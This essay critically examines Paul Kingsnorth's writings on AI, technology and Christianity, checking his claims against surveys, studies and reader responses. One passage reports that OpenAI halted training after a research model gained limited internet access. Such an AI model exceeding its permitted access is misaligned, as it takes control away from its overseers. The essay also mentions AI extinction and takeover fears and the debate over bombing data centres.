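Kingsnorth reports that over half of those developing AI see at least a ten per cent chance that it will lead to human extinction. Harris and Raskin had said half of AI researchers, and had specified extinction "from our inability to control AI". The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI. About 740 researchers replied, roughly one in six of those contacted. Fewer than 200 of them answered this question, which also counted permanent disempowerment short of extinction, so the figure rests on a small sample. Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 researchers in 2024, in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a ten per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. "Over half" is a little high, but Kingsnorth's general point holds.

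His second claim is that by November 2022 ChatGPT had "the theory of mind of a seven-year-old child". Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. His figure is lower than that of his source, Raskin, who put the models at seven years old in January 2022 and at almost nine by that November. Both versions rest on work by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who gave language models the false-belief tasks that psychologists use with children. A typical task describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and asks what a person who has read only the label believes is inside. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that by the time Kosinski's study appeared in a journal in 2024, GPT-4's score was 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-olds.

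Others almost immediately disputed what the score meant. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief to detect. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original task, often failed the altered one. That model is long out of date, and Ullman's examples are little guide to the systems of 2026. Kingsnorth also guessed that the machines might overtake us within a year, and on some tests they did. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 beat people at understanding irony, though its training data may have included such tests.

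Kingsnorth's main mistake is to think that tests of theory of mind could show consciousness. He defines theory of mind as assuming that another person is conscious, and calls it "a key indicator of consciousness itself", but a program could predict beliefs very well without experiencing anything. He also says that Sydney had enough theory of mind to convince Roose that Roose was unhappy with his wife. Sydney repeatedly told Roose this, but Roose reported that he was happily married and was not persuaded.

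The third claim is the most garbled. Kingsnorth writes that AIs "trained to communicate in English have started speaking Persian, having secretly taught themselves". In the talk, Raskin explained that the models had been trained on the whole internet, in many languages, and then trained to answer questions only in English. Above a certain size, they could also answer them in Persian. That is surprising, but Persian was already in their training data. "Secretly" seems to come from a different part of the talk, in which Harris said that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". The Persian result probably comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei and colleagues, which lists Persian question-answering among the tasks at which models improved abruptly with size. Other researchers have since argued that such jumps often depend on how the test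 is scored.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About three weeks later Kingsnorth wrote, "No moratorium resulted from this plea, and it never will". The laboratories never agreed to that pause, but OpenAI voluntarily paused some training twice in 2026. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a wider halt, from 20 September to 1 October, to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

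On 30 November two of the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web covered the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Four days later Anthropic, a rival laboratory, offered to work with them but criticised the measure they had suggested.

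So the forecast still stands if a moratorium means what the letter's signatories asked for. An eleven-day halt at one company is much less than that, and OpenAI then resumed, as Kingsnorth would have expected. But he had described an acceleration that continues regardless of how its makers feel, and here the makers became frightened and briefly stopped. Their reason for stopping is also closer to his fears than anything in the Sydney transcript.

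### What the readers contributed

Kingsnorth says he read Steiner while preparing the essay because "quite a few" readers had written to him advising it, and Steiner led him to Ahriman and Black. This is the clearest case so far of subscribers changing what he wrote, but the underlying idea did not come from them. In Plough's interview *The Technology of Demons* (August 2023), he agreed that some years earlier he had written a short story, "The Basilisk", in which the internet is a portal for things to come through. He said it was speculative fiction then, but now he was not so sure.

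The objections under *The Universal* were better than one might expect from such a friendly audience. One reader pointed out that a Silicon Valley company would naturally talk up its product, as others had when they promised driverless cars for everyone. Another doubted the Persian story and insisted that the programmers knew exactly how it had happened. That reader was right to be suspicious but too confident, since developers often can't explain what their models learn. In what appears to be his reply, Kingsnorth said that he was writing about the whole internet and that AI was "just the latest manifestation of something much bigger". This changed the subject without addressing the claim, and three months later The Free Press printed it with the secret self-teaching still included.

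A second group of readers thought the demons were psychological. One urged Kingsnorth to read James Hillman, a psychologist in the tradition of Carl Jung, to find the source of the demons "within us". When the thread turned to whether demons exist outside human agency, his whole answer seems to have been "Obviously", which goes well beyond the essay. One reader politely asked why it was obvious. The same reader found it hard to tell inner causes from outer ones, and heard in Sydney's words echoes of the angry teenagers and shallow journalists whose writing had supplied its training data. This is the best objection in the thread, because it explains the transcript without a demon while accepting that it is eerie. Kingsnorth does not seem to have answered it.

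Some readers said that a tool is only a tool. Kingsnorth replied that he had tackled the "fallacy" of neutral technology many times and did not accept it. Another reader offered a better argument than his: a phone, unlike a screwdriver, collects information that someone might later use against its owner. This argument doesn't depend on theology, and it rests on a real difference between digital devices and most older tools.

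But the thread could also make people more credulous. A reader with psychiatric training described frightening experiences with a Ouija board as a teenager, and someone, quite possibly Kingsnorth, replied: "The Internet as global ouija board. Now there's a thought." A self-described sceptic, who had regarded AI as a sophisticated predictor of language, then began to wonder whether randomness might "open a portal". By August Kingsnorth was telling Plough that somebody had recently described the internet to him as a giant Ouija board. He added that the first Apple computer went on sale in 1976 for $666.66, though he allowed that this might be a coincidence or a joke. Steve Wozniak, who designed the machine and also introduced Harris and Raskin's talk, has said he simply liked repeating digits.

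### The reprints and the Antichrist

The Free Press ran its condensed version on 12 July 2023, under the title *Rage Against the Machine*. The day before, it had published the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that AI will save the world. The pairing did not help Kingsnorth with readers who had not already been reading him for two years. In the comments, one reader complained that Andreessen had at least reasoned scientifically, and that Kingsnorth made it too easy to believe Andreessen's charge that critics of AI are cultists. Another doubted that Kingsnorth was a rigorous thinker, or that he would claim to be one. Others defended him, saying that people like Andreessen had no way of even discussing meaning. One commenter repeated the Persian story as proof that AI was already out of control.

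The most interesting reply accepted Kingsnorth's picture of humanity producing a new being but rejected his conclusion. This reader argued that people would then be like the cells of an embryo, and that it would make no sense for the cells to object. Kingsnorth would answer that a person made in God's image is not a cell. But that answer comes from his faith, not from the image of a growing body, which a technologist can view with a parent's pride.

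*Touchstone*, an American Christian magazine, suited the essays better. In *AI Demonic*, Kingsnorth (2023) made the case there to readers who already believed in demons, and included the complaint from *The Neon God* about religious leaders who think technology is neutral. *Touchstone* returned to the newsletter in its November/December 2026 issue, with a piece that begins with Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who predicted superhuman machine intelligence in 1993. Vinge listed several routes to it, one of which was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". This is very close to the picture in *The Universal*, though Vinge had no interest in Ahriman.

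Kingsnorth also used the essays in *Against the Machine*. The monk with the smartphone appears towards the end, and *We're All Cooked* (2025), a review in RealClearBooks, takes its title from him: if the monks of Athos are scrolling, "we're all cooked". The book also keeps the passage about the body, which Freddie Sayers read back to Kingsnorth at the UnHerd event in September 2025. Sayers asked whether he meant it or whether this was just Silicon Valley's excitable way of talking.

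Kingsnorth stood by the claim that a mind is developing, telling Sayers, "I think that's true. I'll stand by that". He said he did not know what the mind was. It might be the Antichrist, something demonic or something humans can create, although he doubted that humans could create a mind at all. He called his view an intuition, said he was not trying to prove anything, and warned that it is "very easy to predict the rise of the Antichrist every five minutes". This is more careful than "Obviously". His doubt also sits oddly with his claim unless the mind comes from somewhere else, and he wouldn't commit himself on that.

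Kingsnorth did offer a test of sorts, saying that over the next five years either AI would prove to be a bubble and everyone had made a fuss about nothing, or the world would move into "very uncharted territory". Both could happen, since investors can lose their money on a technology that works, as many did with the railways, and neither outcome would show whether there was a demon in AI.

Sayers also pressed Kingsnorth on data centres. Kingsnorth had quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Writing in *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky had called for an international ban that governments would enforce, if necessary, by air strikes on rogue data centres. Kingsnorth retold this as a call to bomb the data centres of any country that develops AI and destroy its electricity network. He said that bombing the centres "would be a good idea" if they really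 were developing superhuman AI, but that someone would build more unless people learned to see the world differently. He believes in non-violent direct action and thinks it can be right to destroy a machine if nobody gets hurt. On whether to bomb the data centres or read Iain McGilchrist, the psychiatrist whose account of the two halves of the brain he admires, he said, "Probably both, but I don't know." He said he would never use an AI himself, and five months later he was asking other writers to refuse it too.

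## How Kingsnorth says to live with the Machine

Kingsnorth had advised refusal since January 2023, when he turned from what had gone wrong to what people might do about it. The subtitles of his three main essays on the subject give a rough outline of his advice. *The Savage Reservation* is about "Refusing the Total System", *The Jellyfish Tribe* is about "the raw and the cooked and the giving of the slip", and *The Raindance*, published in June, offers a "Counterculture for reactionary radicals". He does not think anyone can beat the Machine head-on. City Journal sums up the remedy in his book as a retreat to the margins, where like-minded people can slowly form new customs, myths and rituals.

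### The raw and the cooked

The distinction comes from *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), a history of the hill peoples of South-East Asia by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott argued that many of these people were descended from people who had fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, conscription and slavery, and were not leftovers from an earlier age. They moved often and grew crops that officials found hard to count. Some lived in "jellyfish tribes", groups so loosely organised that a conqueror could find no chief to bargain with. Chinese officials called the peoples outside their control "raw" barbarians and those who had submitted "cooked".

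Kingsnorth uses the Chinese insults "raw" and "cooked" for two ways people can choose to refuse the Machine. Raw refusers leave the system as far as they can, while cooked refusers live inside it and set limits. His sense of "cooked" is more favourable than the Chinese one, since the cooked barbarians Scott describes had mostly given in.

Scott himself pointed out a more serious problem with the model. He thought his argument largely stopped applying after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft and telephones let states reach the hills. His fugitives had depended on distance, which modern technology largely removes. Kingsnorth had found mobile phone masts even on Mount Athos. The hill peoples also survived by moving, which is hard to reconcile with Kingsnorth's praise of roots. Crisis Magazine similarly complains that their example is not much help to families settled in particular places.

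The same review finds the rest of the advice too abstract. At the end of the book, Kingsnorth says that people could build communities, write books or plant trees, but that none of it will solve all the world's problems. He himself suggests that people "raindance on the astroturf", to call down the Spirit and defy the Machine. This is a good image for acting without any assurance of success, but it offers little help to a reader who wants practical steps.

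Andrew Perlot, who reviewed the book in his own newsletter, complains that Kingsnorth likes the idea of people living on the margins but suggests no policies that would make it easier. At the UnHerd event in May 2023, Kingsnorth had explained why he starts with personal change: "If you try to change the world without changing yourself, then you get Bolshevism." That is a reason to distrust revolutions, but a poor one for ignoring small laws, such as one requiring shops to take cash or public offices to serve people without smartphones. Such laws would help with Kingsnorth's own complaint that it gets harder every day to bank, park a car or reach a human official without the Machine.

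### Technological ascesis

In the second of his April 2023 essays on the internet, Kingsnorth presents refusal as a religious practice. In the shorter version for The Free Press, he argues that a spiritual crisis needs a spiritual response, and proposes "technological ascesis". Ascesis is the Greek word for the self-discipline, or self-denial, of Christian monks and hermits.

For most people this means choosing limits and keeping to them. Kingsnorth's own limits ruled out smartphones, health passports, QR codes and state-run digital currency. He carried a "dumb phone", limited his time online, turned the computer off at weekends, and avoided sat navs, smart meters and Alexas. His family had moved from England to Ireland so that they could afford a small plot of land, teach their children at home and grow some of their own food. He seems to take longer breaks as well. In February 2025, Patheos'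 *Paul Kingsnorth's Erasmus Lecture, Revisited* described him as just back from a "media fast".

He then admits that all this may fail. If something spiritual is at work in the network, he writes, "this kind of moderation is not going to cut it", because people would still be helping to build their own replacements, only more slowly. The alternative is to live like a desert hermit, which means taking a hammer to the smartphone, selling the laptop, leaving the internet forever and joining others who have done the same. Kingsnorth leaves each reader to decide when to take that step.

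Miller argues in *Against Paul Kingsnorth's 'Against the Machine'* that the book "pulls its punch" here. The argument, in substance, is that a cooked life is an honest answer only if the danger is smaller than Kingsnorth has claimed. Miller, who is also an Orthodox Christian, is right about the logic, because switching the internet off on Saturdays makes little sense as a compromise if it may be a body for the Antichrist. Kingsnorth more or less said so in 2023.

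But Kingsnorth's practice is more sensible than his theory. Dee (2026), in *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, accuses writers like him of having a framework with no way to distinguish a cochlear implant from a brain chip, and asks whether the smallpox vaccine was a spiritual catastrophe. The Ecological Citizen's *Opposing the machine* (2026) asks when he plans to give up antibiotics and anaesthesia. Neither is on his list. He says he avoids things "designed either to addict me or to harvest my information". That test is usable, and it would allow eyeglasses. But he rarely applies it when he writes about the Machine as a whole.

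Kingsnorth anticipates the charge of hypocrisy. "It's imperfect, of course", he writes, "here I am writing on the internet", and he adds that he never meant to live a pure life, only to test what is still possible. A review in Crisis Magazine objects that he owns fertile land, so he could throw away the computer and farm, though that would also silence his criticism of the Machine. The review argues more persuasively that if Kingsnorth sees good in his writing, the internet may be a qualified good and not just a necessary evil. He can't easily accept this, because he wrote in *The Neon God* that the sacred and the digital are "fatal to each other". Yet one of his readers traced a journey into the Orthodox Church to an essay in his newsletter.

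Dee suspects that opposition to technology has become a product, with bestsellers, expensive conferences and a homesteading look for Instagram. She likes Kingsnorth's work and acknowledges that he has a mortgage to pay. Her criticism applies better to the conferences than to his newsletter, which by then was free.

Few people can copy him, though. In a comment on the farmer and writer Smaje's review of the book, one reader wrote that they wanted to be a raw barbarian but found it "practically impossible given the demands of modernity". Kingsnorth can work from a smallholding, whereas a nurse has to work at a hospital and may need an app to see the rota.

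Miller sees an irony in the idea of leaving, because the liberal order that Kingsnorth condemns lets people homeschool, start a farm co-operative or follow a monastic rule. But liberalism alone doesn't secure the freedom to homeschool. Ireland's constitution guarantees it, while Germany, which is no less liberal, mostly forbids it. Still, a modern state protects Kingsnorth's freedom to homeschool, and he says little about how he would keep it without one.

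A retreat to the home also raises the question of who does the work there. In *Keep the Home Fires Burning*, another of the newsletter's essays, Kingsnorth wrote that the premodern woman had "more agency and power than her contemporary counterpart". The Ecological Citizen calls this daft, pointing out that such women had no vote and no legal redress for rape within the family. The writer Sharon Blackie published a reply on her Substack. Kingsnorth has a case if he means that wives once had a productive trade in the farmhouse and lost it to the factory, but the statement is very hard to defend as a general claim about power.

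### Wells, saints and the woods

Kingsnorth changed direction within weeks of *The Raindance*. "I take the collapse for granted", he told his subscribers that summer. "I am done writing about it." He reckoned he had been staring into the abyss for about fifteen years, and he quoted Aldous Huxley's warning that being more against the devil than for God is "exceedingly dangerous".

He also conceded that not everyone could follow him to a smallholding. He still thought that people, place and prayer held the essence of the good life, but he now wrote that it was "not attainable to many of us now". He suggested that this was perhaps a time to wander instead of being at home. That is more honest than telling everyone to put down roots, and it helps explain why he spends much of the following series travelling to holy places.

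One series visits fifty holy wells, springs associated with a saint where people go to pray or seek a cure. Another takes readers on Sunday pilgrimages. In the Scriptorium, the newsletter's book club, readers read Christian books together. The Wild Saints series tells the lives of people who looked for God in forests, caves and other lonely places. Miller, who disputes nearly everything in the book, says the posts about wells have fascinated him.

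The essay on the wild saints opens with a tenth-century Irish poem about a hermit's hut. Kingsnorth quotes its lines about an ash tree, hazel, watercress, tame swine and bees. The hermit ends by saying that though he sings to Christ, "I fare no worse than you do." In the full poem, he is speaking to his brother, a king, who has asked him why he doesn't sleep in a bed.

Kingsnorth begins with his long-held feeling that Christianity "needs to go back to the woods", then wonders whether he means Christians. He loved the woods before he loved God. When he looks into his heart, he suspects that he doesn't love God at all and only says he does because a public Christian is supposed to. He can see the trees, the bogs and the moors, and has slept out there with his children, but he cannot see God and knows nothing about him. Then he reads this back and decides that, at a fundamental level, "it is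 not true at all".

He gives no advice here, and the hermit is a much rawer figure than he is. But he writes with less certainty than in the Machine essays, and the writing is better because he contradicts himself before anyone else can. The Ecological Citizen's reviewer thinks Kingsnorth has turned from the living earth to a disembodied spirit above it. That may be fair to the book, which focuses on humanity, but it hardly fits this writing, in which he looks for God among yew trees and badgers.

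### Against "Christian civilisation"

Kingsnorth mourned Christendom and then became a Christian, but he does not want Christendom back. He rejected the idea on 28 October 2024, when he gave the annual Erasmus Lecture in New York for *First Things*, an American religious magazine. The magazine's *The 2024 Erasmus Lecture* (2024) advertised his view that using religion as social glue, whether or not it is true, is "a deadly trap".

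The printed text, First Things' *Against Christian Civilization*, starts at the Little Bighorn battlefield, then turns to Ohiyesa, a Dakota Sioux who became a doctor, a writer and a Christian under the name Charles Alexander Eastman. After thirty-five years, Ohiyesa concluded that there was "no such thing as 'Christian civilization'", because Christianity and civilization were irreconcilable. Kingsnorth asks what would follow if God agreed with him. In Genesis, people start as gardeners, and farming, metalwork, murder and cities come only after the Fall. When the Israelites demand a king, the prophet Samuel warns them that he will take their sons, their crops and their freedom. God finally comes as a poor carpenter and is killed when he goes to the city.

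Among living people, Kingsnorth mainly criticizes the writer Ayaan Hirsi Ali and the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Hirsi Ali explained her conversion to Christianity largely by the West's need for a unifying story against its enemies. In a video, Peterson told the churches to offer young men a land to conquer and to stop fighting for social justice. Kingsnorth notes that Peterson never mentions Christ in the video, and he cites the passage in the Letter of James where the rich are told to weep for the wages they have kept back from their workers.

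Most of his critics accept this part. Public Discourse (2025) commends him for insisting that Christians must hold their faith to be true, not merely useful, but finds serious errors in his larger claim. First Things' *For Christian Civilization* (2024) interprets that claim to mean that the teachings of Jesus may be incompatible with civilisation itself.

American Reformer's *Revealing the City of God* disputes the larger claim. It argues that a garden is not a wilderness, so Eden was already a civilised place. Even if cities came after the Fall, that would not make them sinful, and the Bible ends in a city, the New Jerusalem. Once a Christian community exists, it also has to settle questions of culture and politics.

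The point about the garden is clever but stretches the word "civilised", which Kingsnorth was using for life in cities and states. The New Jerusalem is a real difficulty for him, though according to the reply itself, God builds that city and people only receive it, which is a reason to doubt any human plan to build it. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because Kingsnorth homeschools, runs a book club and sends people on pilgrimages, all small pieces of a Christian culture. The abbeys he named his newsletter after went on to own land and trade in wool, and Miller, following the sociologist Rodney Stark, traces capitalism back to the monasteries.

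The lecture also shows how far he had moved. In *The Dream of the Rood* he had blamed the West's troubles on its loss of Christ and set aside the question of whether Christianity was true. The two views are compatible, since a historian may describe what a faith did for a society without recommending it as a remedy, but readers had some excuse for taking the earlier essay as a recommendation. Kingsnorth answered his critics in a newsletter essay, *The Vagabond King*, and also replied to the American Reformer writer under a podcast on YouTube. Patheos thanked him for linking to its criticism, although some of his response did not seem to apply to that criticism.

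### Writers Against AI

*Writers Against AI*, published on 12 February 2026, moves from personal limits to something like collective action. Kingsnorth starts with the public library of his childhood and with the book, perhaps the only technology he ever fell in love with. He argues that humans are storytelling animals and that machines may soon write their stories. He expects AI to write serious novels and poems that nobody can tell from human ones, and says that plenty may be better. He says he does not care much about jobs, even his own. He fears that people will lose the ability to understand reality, and that writers will lose the quiet in which stories come to them.

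His chief opponent is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Kingsnorth contrasts Amodei's hopeful 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, with *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers. He presents this as a lurch from H. G. Wells to the dystopias of Yevgeny Zamyatin "in two short years". But the essays are about fifteen months apart, and Amodei writes near the start of the first that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be.

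Kingsnorth also writes that the coming systems "will not be especially motivated to obey", but the passage he quotes from Amodei allows for anything from "completely pliant and obedient" to strange and alien. Kingsnorth describes Amodei as a year away from AI that builds its own successors, but Amodei wrote one to two years.

He is more convincing when he asks why a man who issues such warnings keeps building AI. Kingsnorth leaves out Amodei's answer, which is that other companies would carry on if one stopped, and autocracies would carry on if the democracies stopped. This may well be a convenient argument for someone who runs an AI company, but a campaign of refusal needs to answer it more than any other. Kingsnorth also says that both essays struggle to explain what humans would be for. In the 2024 essay Amodei at least tries, noting that most people are not the best in the world at anything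 and don't seem to mind.

The quarrel is partly personal, because Anthropic had pirated four of Kingsnorth's books, including *Alexandria*, his 2021 novel about a benevolent AI that removes humanity from the earth. He reports that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action, and concludes that sometimes "the little guy strikes back, and wins".

Kingsnorth has the piracy and the settlement sum right, but he omits the ruling that came first. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, decided that training an AI on books was fair use, which requires no permission. He faulted Anthropic for downloading more than seven million pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works. By Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could lawfully have bought *Alexandria* second-hand,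 scanned it and trained on it, as it did with many other printed books. The authors won compensation for the piracy but no right to stop companies from training AI on their books. If Kingsnorth wants that right, he will need a ruling from a higher court or a new law, which would bring him back to the policies he avoids.

Kingsnorth asks writers to make three pledges: not to use AI in their work as writers, not to support writers who do, and to support writers, illustrators and editors whose work is entirely human-made. He has "no funding and no plan", and anyone who agrees can take part without joining an organisation. Justin Clark, a craftsman in Colorado, designed free logos for supporters to print in their books. In *Against AI*, Kingsnorth provides a second set for readers who accept the same three pledges, though the first applies only to writers.

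The promise not to support writers who use AI is the troublesome one. As worded, it covers a novelist who asks a chatbot to check a date, or a disabled writer who relies on AI to turn speech into text. Kingsnorth's explanation is narrower and covers only those who use the technology "to replace human creativity". He does not say which version binds people. If nobody can tell machine prose from human prose, as he predicts, his supporters will mostly shun writers who admit to using AI. The Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, launched a more practical scheme in January 2025. Its "Human Authored" mark permits AI for spelling and grammar, and a public register lists the books that carry it.

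The first comments under the essay were friendly but did not address this problem. One reader, an author, had asked Search Press, a craft publisher, to print a statement that a book was made without AI, and the publisher now offers this to all its authors. Another reader mentioned WarGate Books, a small publisher of military science fiction that labels its books "AI Free: Made with Soul". Both had acted before Kingsnorth did, so although they show that others were doing something similar, they are not evidence that anyone followed him.

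His clearest recruit is *Mortise & Tenon*, an American magazine about woodworking with hand tools. Klein says in *The Prompt is Not the Craft* that the magazine built a website for the campaign, with Kingsnorth's permission, and has begun to print the logo in all its publications. The magazine had long forbidden its authors to use generative AI, so the logo marks an existing rule. The campaign has no membership list, so the number of other writers who have taken the pledges is unknown.

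Klein, who edits the magazine, also thinks through some questions that Kingsnorth left open. He admits that AI is now in his search engine, his email and the software behind his web shop. He sets a clear limit on using it, though other people would draw the line elsewhere. He lets a program flag a misspelling, but he turns off automatic correction and will not take a suggestion for a better phrase.

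Klein also has a better reason for refusing. He says the machines' words are empty, however good they sound, because "there is no one who means anything by them". Kingsnorth can't object to the quality of the writing, since he has conceded that machines may write well. He would also have trouble using Klein's argument, because he wrote in 2023 that a mind was developing in the machines.
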